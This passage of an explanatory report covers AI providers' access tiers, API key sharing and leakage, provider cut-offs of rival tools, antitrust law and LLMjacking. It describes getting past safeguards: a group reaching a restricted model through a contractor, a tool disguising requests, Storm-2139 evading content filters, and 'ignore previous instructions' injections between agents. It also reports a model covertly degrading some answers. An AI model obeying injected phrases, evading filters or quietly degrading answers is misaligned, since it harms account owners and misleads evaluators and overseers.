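| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malicious software |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and specialised cyber models for authorised test attacks |
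| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | A model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, its rating above "High" |

Paying for the service does not guarantee approval, and after approval an administrator still has to enable the tier for particular users or projects. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling or proxying their access, embedding it in a product or extending it to outside users. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner's identity with a secret nobody can copy off it. OpenAI warns in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

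Anthropic checks identities through an outside company, Persona. It asks individuals for a physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and organisations for a registration number as well, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. The prompt may appear when a customer wants certain capabilities or when Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that then fail the check. Applicants to its Cyber Verification Program describe their security work and attest to security controls that depend on the tier, according to *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Individuals can get only the tier for defensive work.

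In the most restrictive case, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that defenders could repair important software first. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). After several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, the company announced places for about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements.

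Later that month, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how Fable 5 blocks some risky cybersecurity and biology requests and passes users who ask about those subjects to a weaker model. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only listed organisations may use the version with fewer restrictions.

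### How a transferred key defeats a tier

The provider checks a customer's identity when they apply, but doesn't repeat the check each time a program sends a request. OpenAI says that when a developer signs in to Codex with an API key, "Access follows that project and its approved models." Suppose an approved security firm gives such a key to a friend. The friend has shown no ID and explained no purpose, yet can use models that OpenAI would have refused to an unknown applicant. Sharing an ordinary key makes it harder to trace who used it and may run up a bill, but sharing a high-tier key also gives the recipient capabilities that the provider deliberately withheld.

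A hardware security key protects a person's login but not an API key stored on a server, because the program there sends requests without anyone present to press the device. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also requires that the API key work only from listed network addresses, a restriction that is optional for ordinary keys. The restriction does not help if the thief controls a computer at a listed address, or if the approved customer forwards someone else's requests through its own server.

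Mythos Preview shows how quickly people can get round a restricted release. Members of a private chat group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They guessed where the model was by combining the access of one member, an Anthropic contractor, with leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

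The published account describes the same weakness, although it does not mention a transferred API key. A group that Anthropic had never approved used access given to one person for a particular job. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. Anthropic wants to reach more defenders, but tiers are hard to expand safely because every new organisation adds people and credentials that Anthropic has to trust.

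### The end users behind legitimate products

The strongest objection to the traceability argument is that permitted apps also hide their users from the provider. If the provider can accept thousands of unidentified tenants using its model through the lease-advice firm's key, it is not obvious why it should object when the firm shares the key with one client whose name and address the firm knows.

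Tenants' requests pass through the firm's server, where the firm can log them, connect them to a login and block a particular person. A client with the firm's key sends requests straight to the provider, so the firm may see only that usage has risen. The provider can therefore ask the firm to trace a request to a tenant, but the firm may have no records for tracing one to the client. Contracts reinforce this control by making the firm responsible for its end users.

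A product can also limit what its end users can obtain from a model. In August 2026 Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk. Someone who uses a repair tool might receive suggested fixes but be unable to ask the model for an attack program. Anthropic and its partners also monitor the model to keep it within its task. The argument is persuasive for a tool with one narrow function but weak for a general chatbot, whose users can ask anything.

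For broader products, the main link to end users is an optional code that identifies each one. Developers have a practical reason to send these codes, because OpenAI may then respond to suspicious cyber activity by suspending only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation. Developers can also have OpenAI send warnings about a particular code to their own investigators. The codes can pass through intermediaries. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its gateway forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

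A developer can even offer a verified tier to its own customers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, lets a business customer create a group of users and apply for Anthropic's approval to switch on the less restricted version of certain Claude models. Anthropic then knows much more about the people behind the requests than it would with an ordinary app. Cursor warns in *Cyber Safeguards* that it cannot honour zero data retention for those requests, so the customer gives up some privacy in exchange.

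These measures depend on the developer's honesty and effort. The developer creates the codes, so a provider cannot easily tell whether one code represents one person or a hundred. At OpenAI, a developer that sends codes with text requests must also send them with image requests, or OpenAI cannot use the codes to trace the images. The measures do not help if the developer is the wrongdoer, as the dating-app studio was.

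Relays are the hardest case for the providers' reply. A relay's customers send their requests through its server, just as tenants send theirs through the lease-advice firm's. The relay's operator could keep logs and give every customer a code, but many operators don't want to because they sell access to people whom the provider excludes. However, a reseller that verified its customers and sent an accurate code for each would give the provider a clearer trace than many permitted apps do. Traceability is therefore a strong reason to forbid handing over bare keys and a good reason to set conditions on resale, but a weaker reason to ban resale altogether.

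## The case that these controls protect the provider's market and limit outside scrutiny

Traceability cannot justify a ban on competing products, because a firm could verify its staff, guard its key and log every request, and still break Anthropic's terms by building a rival to Claude Code. Critics point to such bans when they argue that providers use their contracts partly to stop customers from becoming competitors. They also argue that a provider that can disable a key can enforce its own reading of the contract without going to court.

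### Buying from a competitor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models and also sell finished products built on them. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), this is an inherent conflict of interest, because a provider can give its own products full access while degrading or refusing service to rival ones. The lease-advice firm faces little risk from this while no provider offers help to tenants. If one begins to, the firm will be buying its main input from a competitor that sets the price, rate limits and rules, and can see the firm's traffic grow.

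Figma, which makes design software, was an Anthropic partner when Anthropic released a competing product, Claude Design, in April 2026. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, complained publicly that Anthropic had not been consistently candid, according to Bu Shuqing (2026), who summarised *Wall Street Journal* reporting for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Several founders concluded that Anthropic could launch a rival to their products at any time and began to seriously consider cheaper open models.

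Critics also object that the competing-use clause treats very different companies alike. A company that trains a copy of Claude on a million of its answers competes with Anthropic, and so does one that writes its own code editor, pays for every request and wins customers because its editor is better, but only the first has copied anything from the model. Perplexity reserves the right to disable the keys of apps that compete with it. A ban on copied interfaces would have the same fault, because it would catch both a fraudulent imitation of ChatGPT and an honest product that uses a familiar layout so that people can switch without learning new screens. Some critics add that AI companies, which trained their models on other people's work, are poorly placed to complain of copying.

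Providers can reply that few businesses willingly supply their competitors, and that a dissatisfied developer can buy a model elsewhere. But switching takes work, because the developer has to rewrite its instructions for the model, repeat its tests and explain any changes to its users.

A developer can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to competition. A US order in June 2026 covered both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public model, Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reported that the government had told Anthropic only to bar foreign nationals, but the company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Developers who had built on Fable 5 lost access without having broken any rule.

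Dependence on one supplier is a risk whatever the supplier's motives. Critics make the narrower charge that providers have used this dependence against rivals. One can test this charge by asking, each time a provider cut off a rival's access, whether it would have done the same to a customer that was not a rival.

### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor that offers programmers a choice of AI models, and it competes with Claude Code. In early June 2025, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three Claude 3.x models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had been willing to pay for the capacity, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf removed direct access for free and trial users, looked for capacity at other companies that host the models, and cut the price of Google's Gemini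 2.5 Pro in the editor by a quarter. Programmers could still use Claude in Windsurf by entering their own API keys.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason. He argued that it would be strange for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). His second reason was limited computing capacity.

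OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. Google hired the company's executives, and Windsurf merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software. By 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

By Kaplan's account, Anthropic cut this customer's access mainly because of who might soon own it. Safety does not explain the decision, since his reported explanation included no misuse or breach of contract, and Anthropic still let the same programmers use its models with their own API keys. Limited computing capacity explains somewhat more, because only some users would go to the trouble of using their own keys, which would reduce demand. But a company short of capacity still has to choose which customers to serve.

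### OpenAI and xAI

Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to the Claude API. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models, according to *WIRED* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and how the models handled subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

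Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI defended its use as industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. OpenAI called Anthropic's decision to revoke its access disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

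The two companies were partly describing different activities. The clause forbids using Anthropic's product to build a competing one, which includes using Claude Code to write software for GPT-5. Giving both models the same question and comparing their answers is a way of measuring them, and a company can hardly know whether its model is safer than others without doing so. Anthropic accepts this distinction and promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but it did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. Because the limits of the exception are so unclear, other developers cannot safely rely on it.

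Anthropic's stated reason was that OpenAI had breached the competing-use clause, which would have applied only to a rival. In its reported statements, Anthropic did not accuse OpenAI of distillation or dangerous use.

In January 2026, staff at xAI, since renamed SpaceXSI, lost access to Claude in the code editor Cursor. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told them that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for all its major competitors, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. The staff were end users of Cursor, which was Anthropic's customer. A provider that can have particular end users blocked inside another company's product can use that power against a competitor's engineers as well as against misuse.

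### Coding tools and flat-rate plans

A longer dispute concerns subscriptions. API customers pay Anthropic per token, while subscribers to the plans in dispute pay a flat $20 to $200 a month and can use Claude Code up to a limit. OpenCode, a coding tool with public source code, let people log in with their Claude subscription and labelled its requests so that Anthropic's servers would treat them as coming from Claude Code.

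Around 9 January 2026, Anthropic began rejecting these requests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside tools caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose. VentureBeat reported that users often blamed the model when such a tool failed. Garry's List, an advocacy site that opposed the block, complained that it came without warning or a transition period. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company began reversing those bans.

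Anthropic changed its position several times over the rest of the year.

| Date in 2026 | What changed for Claude subscribers who use outside tools |
|---|---|
| January | Anthropic blocks tools that pass their requests off as Claude Code's |
| 4 April | Plans no longer cover OpenClaw, an AI agent program; users must pay extra or use an API key |
| Mid-May | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit for outside tools, spent at API prices |
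| 15 June | Anthropic pauses the May plan; outside apps still draw on the subscription's limits |
| 7 October | Max, Ultra and Team plans gain monthly credits for the API |

Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) is the source for the last two changes. The April change caused the most anger. OpenClaw can browse the web, answer messages and run code all day. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 135,000 copies running at the time. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI in February. He and an investor asked Anthropic for gentler terms and, by their account, won a one-week delay. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own tool and then locking out open source. Anthropic offered subscribers a credit of one month's fee and discounts of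 up to 30% on extra usage. Some users still reported that their costs rose 10 to 50 times.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, cited limited capacity as the reason and said Anthropic was putting customers of its own products and API first. There is good evidence for the shortage. Anthropic had struggled with capacity for months, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and when it obtained a large new computing cluster, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on several plans and raised API limits for its Opus models.

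The flat price was also too low for agents. The Next Web put a full day of OpenClaw at $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges, at least five months' fees on the $200 plan. Those figures overstate Anthropic's loss because they reflect its prices rather than its costs. But outside tools did cost Anthropic more than Claude Code for the same work. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that Claude Code is designed to reuse text the model has already processed, a technique called prompt caching, and that many outside tools did this badly.

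Critics can answer that Anthropic subsidised its own tool as well. One programmer quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. A rival buying the same tokens through the API would have to charge at least that much to break even, while Anthropic charged $200. Scarce capacity is a reason to limit heavy use, and poor caching is a reason to charge wasteful tools more, but neither is a good reason to deny an efficient outside tool Claude Code's flat rate, since Anthropic could presumably measure each tool's waste.

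Part of the current rule does serve security. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids developers from collecting or storing subscribers' logins and requires people to sign in through Anthropic's system. A service that holds thousands of logins could leak or resell them. But the security concern is weaker for a program that runs on the subscriber's own computer and sends requests from the subscriber's account. OpenCode disguised its requests, which misled Anthropic about which software was sending them, but Anthropic still knew which account to hold responsible.

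The rule also bars developers from offering a Claude login in their apps, and Anthropic may enforce it without notice. Yet the June update describes outside apps as drawing on subscription limits, so developers may struggle to tell what is allowed.

Other providers made different choices. In mid-February 2026, Google restricted the accounts of some AI Ultra subscribers without warning because they had used Gemini through OpenClaw, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a post on a personal blog. OpenAI let OpenCode and other outside tools use its Codex subscriptions, and in May it offered new business customers two months of Codex free, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

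Google's action makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply punishing Steinberger for joining OpenAI, because Google had similar reasons to worry about agents on flat-rate plans. OpenAI's policy shows that a provider can allow outside tools, although a company trying to win customers may accept losses that a company short of computing capacity cannot.

### When refusing a rival is illegal

In the United States, a company can usually refuse to supply a competitor without breaking the law. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Fights Loom as Companies Seek to Protect Platforms* explains that under the refusal-to-deal doctrine, antitrust law should not force companies to deal with their rivals, with limited exceptions.

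The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a dispute between ski resorts. The owner of three of Aspen's four mountains ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its own tickets to that rival even at full price. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company. An article on the competition-policy site ProMarket suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a maker of AI chips that refuses to supply companies outside its investment portfolio.

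Like the smaller resort in *Aspen*, Windsurf was willing to pay an established supplier that cut it off. But an antitrust claim of this kind requires the supplier to have monopoly power, and Windsurf could immediately promote Gemini to its users. The *Aspen* court also relied on evidence that the larger resort had given up profitable sales without a good business reason. A provider that is short of computing capacity may give up little by refusing one customer, because it can sell that capacity to another.

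US courts have also made it harder for plaintiffs to avoid the refusal-to-deal doctrine by describing a cut-off as something else. AliveCor, which makes heart-monitoring products, sued Apple for no longer sharing certain data with outside app developers. In early 2026 a federal appeals court treated this as a refusal to deal, not as predatory product design, according to Network Law Review's *Antidote 9*. A toolmaker that sued over losing access to Claude could expect Anthropic to argue that this, too, was a refusal to deal. A complaint about the gap between API and subscription prices would also be difficult, because the Supreme Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals need not leave them a profitable margin.

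European law gives rivals a better chance of getting access, but only if the supplier is dominant. In a 2025 judgment on Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for outside apps, even if an app could survive without the platform. The company may defend a refusal that protects the platform's security. AI providers also build their APIs for outside developers, so the judgment could matter if a regulator found one of them dominant.

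The European Commission's dispute with Meta over WhatsApp shows how a regulator may treat a supplier's reasons for restricting access, although it does not involve a model API. Meta changed its terms for business customers so that rival AI companies could not offer their assistants on WhatsApp, and later offered access for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access until June 2029 or the end of the investigation. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European firms pay for.

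The full decision, published in October, rejects Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the exclusion, that rivals did not need WhatsApp, and that the fees restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A model provider that cited limited capacity as a justification might have to prove the shortage in similar detail. It would have a stronger argument that rivals do not need its product, though, because a developer who loses Claude can buy another model, while an assistant shut out of WhatsApp cannot reach WhatsApp's users in the app they already have open.

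Some US scholars want a new rule because they expect existing law to do little. Brookings proposes to ban unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) would bar providers from using unjust differences in price, speed or quality to throttle competitors. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal hosted by Vanderbilt University, uses Anthropic's January block as a case study and cites earlier disputes over internet providers and banks.

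Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had difficulty defending its treatment of Windsurf, because Windsurf's reported buyer had no bearing on how it used the model. Anthropic could more easily have defended higher prices for tools that made poor use of caching. To resolve the OpenAI case, the proposals would still need to settle whether a company that trains its own frontier model is in a "similar position" to one that only builds an editor.

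### Researchers who test models

Researchers who test a model's safeguards often send the same prompts an attacker would. A researcher has to ask a model how to make a poison, perhaps in hundreds of variations, to find out whether it will answer. An automated filter may then suspend the researcher's account, which can stop the research without the provider having to sue anyone.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for people who test AI models, including by red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Under the legal safe harbour, a provider would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, either by having independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance or by letting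 researchers appeal against a suspension and get reasons for it. This protection matters more for work through an API, because a researcher without a working key cannot finish the experiment.

Since then, providers have mainly offered access by permission. OpenAI's early-access scheme, and the verification programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for security work, give approved people models or functions that others cannot use. Anthropic also takes reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a platform for people who find them, and has stated its exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Verification addresses a fair objection to a safe harbour, which is that attackers would call themselves researchers. However, the provider decides whom to admit, and it may not want to admit its harshest critics. The security programmes are also designed for people who use a model to test other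 software, rather than for people looking for faults in the model itself.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, examined how far providers' rules restrict research. They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025, wrote out each clause of Anthropic's, the most extensive set, and compared the others with it. They found it unclear whether the terms allow some ordinary research. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security work, but the team found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out studies of loneliness or political feeling. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict using a chatbot to impersonate a human, although psychologists sometimes need to do this in experiments.

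The paper also finds that the terms would prohibit research on breaching a model's safeguards, whether or not the researcher calls it red teaming. Even benchmarking may be difficult for companies that build their own AI. Publishing results can also be risky, since SpaceXSI treats information about its services' performance as confidential. Davidson and colleagues studied documents and did not interview researchers, so they can show which projects the rules might prevent but not how often providers have stopped one.

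A provider can also interfere with outside testing without disabling a key. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without any notice to the user, according to Bu. Researchers criticised this as anti-competitive and as an obstacle to measuring the model objectively. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but continued to refuse flagged requests. It argued that foreign adversaries could otherwise use the model to create serious security risks.

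That argument may justify the refusals, even though they also hold back rival developers. It is a weaker defence of keeping safeguards secret. A hidden safeguard is harder for an attacker to probe, but an honest evaluator who doesn't know about it will publish results that understate what the model can do.

Davidson and colleagues want providers to add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, modelled on academic licences for software and data. It would permit genuine research on sensitive subjects under ethical oversight. A university ethics board could then vouch for a researcher whom the provider cannot judge. Independent testers without a university would still need someone to vouch for them, and the vetting and appeals in the 2024 proposal could meet that need.

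## Do keys stay with the people authorised to use them?

A provider can trace a request to an account, but the account identifies the sender only if the key has stayed with the customer. Nobody can count all the keys that have reached unauthorised people, because a key that an employee emails to a friend leaves no public trace. Researchers can count only some of the keys that are exposed publicly.

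### Working keys on live websites

In *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about 10 million websites for keys that still worked. Earlier studies had mostly searched source code. This team used the HTTP Archive, a collection of what a browser receives when it opens a page, including scripts loaded from other companies. They searched the home pages in the September 2025 collection with a program that recognises keys by their format. For 14 services, they then tested each possible key with a harmless request, such as looking up which account it belonged to.

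About 2 million strings had the right format for one of the 14 services, and 1,748 of them worked. Nearly all the others were false alarms, because GitHub's keys resemble many harmless strings. OpenAI, the only one of the 14 whose main business is AI models, accounted for 181 working keys on 256 websites. The team did not test keys for Anthropic or Google's Gemini models. Some of the 283 working Amazon keys may also have given access to AI models that Amazon hosts.

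We can't work out from the study what share of OpenAI's keys leak without knowing how many are in use. The count is also a minimum, because the team looked only at home pages and some keys may have leaked and stopped working before they were tested. Another 856 strings had OpenAI's format but did not work. Demir and colleagues took these to be real keys that someone had already revoked or replaced. If so, more than four in five of the OpenAI keys on these pages were already useless to anyone who found them.

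The team searched earlier collections going back five years and found that the keys that still worked had been public for 12 months on average. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month. OpenAI's keys had been exposed for less time, partly because its API is newer than most of the other services.

The researchers then emailed the affected companies. More than half of the 9,746 messages bounced, but the researchers contacted about 71% of the sites. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys on those sites fell from 1,405 to 706, and the number of exposed OpenAI keys fell by 71%. But removing a key from a page does not disable the key, and old copies of the page may still contain it. The number of working keys fell by only 26% over the same two weeks, from 1,175 to 865.

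After 172 days, 660 keys still worked, more than half of those that had worked on the first day. By then, the number of keys visible on the sites had risen again, to 1,019. The team attributes this rise to developers putting old keys back by accident.

### How a secret gets into a public file

Most of these developers had not knowingly published anything. About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the language that browsers run, and 62% of those were in bundles, files that a build tool makes by combining many scripts.

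Suppose the lease-advice firm's programmer writes only the name of the setting that holds the key, so anyone who checks the source code will find no secret. When the build tool prepares the website, it may still replace the name with the key itself and put the result in a file that every visitor downloads. Popular tools guard against this by copying only settings whose names begin with a certain prefix, but an add-on can override that rule and a developer can defeat it by mistake. One company told the researchers that it had referred to a private key by a name beginning with "PUBLIC".

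Nearly a quarter of the OpenAI keys were in files that the page loaded from another company's servers, the highest share for any of the 14 services. A site's owner may not know that such a file contains a key. In some cases, though, the site's own developers had left the key in the file, and the other company's server only delivered it.

Of the 53 organisations that acknowledged the warning, 39 had not known about the exposure. About 70% of the explanations the team received described the exposure as accidental. In the other cases, the web page used the key, so the developer had put it there on purpose. One developer had scrambled its keys to stop scanning programs from flagging them.

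A contract that forbids customers to sell or transfer keys is aimed at deliberate sharing, so it does little to prevent a faulty build tool from leaking them. A duty to keep keys confidential covers accidental leaks too, but a customer who doesn't know about a leak can't report it or revoke the key.

### Public code and AI agents

Many leaks still come from source code. The security company GitGuardian detected about 23.8 million secrets in code added publicly to GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to figures cited by Kenney and colleagues. This is a vendor's measurement and covers secrets of every kind, not only AI keys. Detected secrets also don't always work; on live websites, only 18% of the strings in OpenAI's format were working keys.

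Platforms that store keys for many developers are another target. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that developers had stored with their applications, and advised them to replace their keys. A key could have been exposed this way even if the developer had handled it correctly.

AI agents may also post keys where others can read them. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, lets only AI agents post. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of Moltbook posts and comments and found 572 strings in the format of an API key, posted by 101 of about 27,000 agents. At least one was in the format of an Anthropic key.

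Zhang and colleagues identified possible keys by matching patterns and did not report testing whether any worked. Some of the strings may have been examples or made up, and the same string may account for several matches, since about half of all comments on the site were exact copies of others. The study is better evidence that agents post strings that look like secrets than of how many accounts were at risk. It also found 5,105 matches for attempts to manipulate other agents with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". An agent that obeys such a message could reveal a key without its owner's permission.

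Models can also memorise keys that appear in their training data and later reproduce them, as Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*.

The vault that Kenney and colleagues tested keeps keys out of the model's reach. In September 2026, they sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none returned a key. The team also scored eight threats from 1 to 25, with and without the vault. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, and from 25 to 12 for hidden instructions in the text an agent reads. It fell only from 20 to 15 for a connection with excessive permissions, because the vault doesn't reduce what the key can do.

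The scores are judgments by the vault maker's employees, but the reasoning behind the smaller reductions is sound. An attacker who takes control of an agent may not need to see its key. If the agent can call an expensive model, the attacker can have it make thousands of calls through the vault, and the owner will pay for them.

### From stolen credentials to a resale market

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the name LLMjacking in May 2024 for running models at a victim's expense. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes a case in which attackers broke into a server through a known flaw in its software, took credentials for the victim's cloud account, and then tried to use Claude models hosted there. Their tools could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure.

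Brucato also found signs of a proxy, a program that routes requests through a pool of stolen accounts. The operator can sell access to the pool without giving buyers the keys, much as legitimate providers sell access to models they keep on their own servers. Buyers therefore can't resell the keys or use them after their subscriptions end.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold increase in model requests in July 2024. According to CyberInsider's summary of Sysdig's data, most of the prompts were for role-playing conversations. Some of the users were in countries such as Russia, where the main AI companies restrict access. These people wanted to use a model for ordinary purposes but could not get access, or did not want to pay for it, under their own names.

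*LLMjacking*, a later Sysdig article (Morin, 2026), reports that attackers added DeepSeek-V3 to their targets within days of its release. Some attackers moved from using models the victim had already enabled to trying to enable others. Customers who have never used an expensive model can therefore still be charged for one if the stolen credential has permission to enable it.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a more organised trade. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They set up honeypots, decoys that imitate badly protected AI services, and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. They linked some of the activity to a marketplace that offered access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment through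 PayPal or in cryptocurrency. The attackers behind the marketplace usually tested a vulnerable system two to eight hours after the system appeared in public scans of the internet.

Most of the weaknesses that Cohen and Fogel describe did not involve a provider's API key. The attackers looked for models that companies ran on their own machines and had left open to the internet without a password. Cohen and Fogel's report is good evidence that people will pay for unauthorised access to AI, but weaker evidence about how much of that access comes from stolen keys.

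Honeypots also record attempts rather than losses. Decoys are designed to be easy to enter, so we can't infer from the number of sessions how many real companies leave their systems open. One attacker can produce thousands of sessions. The 35,000 sessions came from several groups over 40 days, and by late January a separate campaign accounted for 60% of the traffic. Its operators were looking for servers that connect AI models to files and databases, apparently as a way into company networks. We also can't learn from a decoy where a marketplace gets the rest of its supply, which might include stolen keys or accounts that the seller opened itself.

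### Microsoft and Storm-2139

The best-documented case of stolen AI keys began in late July 2024, when Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the people using them had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

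Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. It says some members created the software, others adapted and supplied it to users, often at several price levels, and the users made the images. A user typed a description into a simple web application, which sent the request to Azure through a proxy that added a stolen key. The software also helped users get past Microsoft's content filters. The complaint alleges that users generated thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

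Microsoft's two accounts differ on how the group got the keys. In its complaint, Microsoft says the precise method is unknown and alleges a pattern of systematic theft. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published the same day, states that the group used customer credentials "scraped from public sources". Both accounts may be true, but of different keys. If most of the keys came from public sources, the customers had probably leaked them in the way that Demir and colleagues later measured.

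Microsoft discovered the thefts because the thieves generated prohibited images. Three of the users described in the amended complaint had used the stolen access without, as far as Microsoft could tell, generating anything that broke its rules. If everyone in the group had done the same, the first sign of the thefts might have been a customer's bill. This supports the providers' argument for monitoring content, but it also suggests that thieves who generate nothing prohibited are harder to catch.

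Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. In February 2025 it named four of them, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, but kept the right to bring them again.

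The complaint combines six legal claims:

| Claim | How it applies to the stolen keys |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered Microsoft's computers without authorisation and caused losses of more than $5,000 in a year |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Microsoft's key system controls access to its copyrighted software, and the defendants got round it |
| Lanham Act | Microsoft's trademark is in data attached to each image, which the group's software could remove |
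| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | The defendants acted together as a criminal enterprise |
| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | The defendants interfered with Microsoft's property, in this case its computers |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | The defendants wrongfully interfered with Microsoft's contracts |

The first claim fits the facts best because the defendants never had permission to use these accounts, so Microsoft does not have to rely on a breach of its terms of service. The copyright claim, which treats an API key as a lock on the program that answers the request, is less obvious because the users wanted pictures and had no apparent interest in copying Microsoft's software.

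The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but it was an anonymous accusation from a rival and so is poor evidence for the number.

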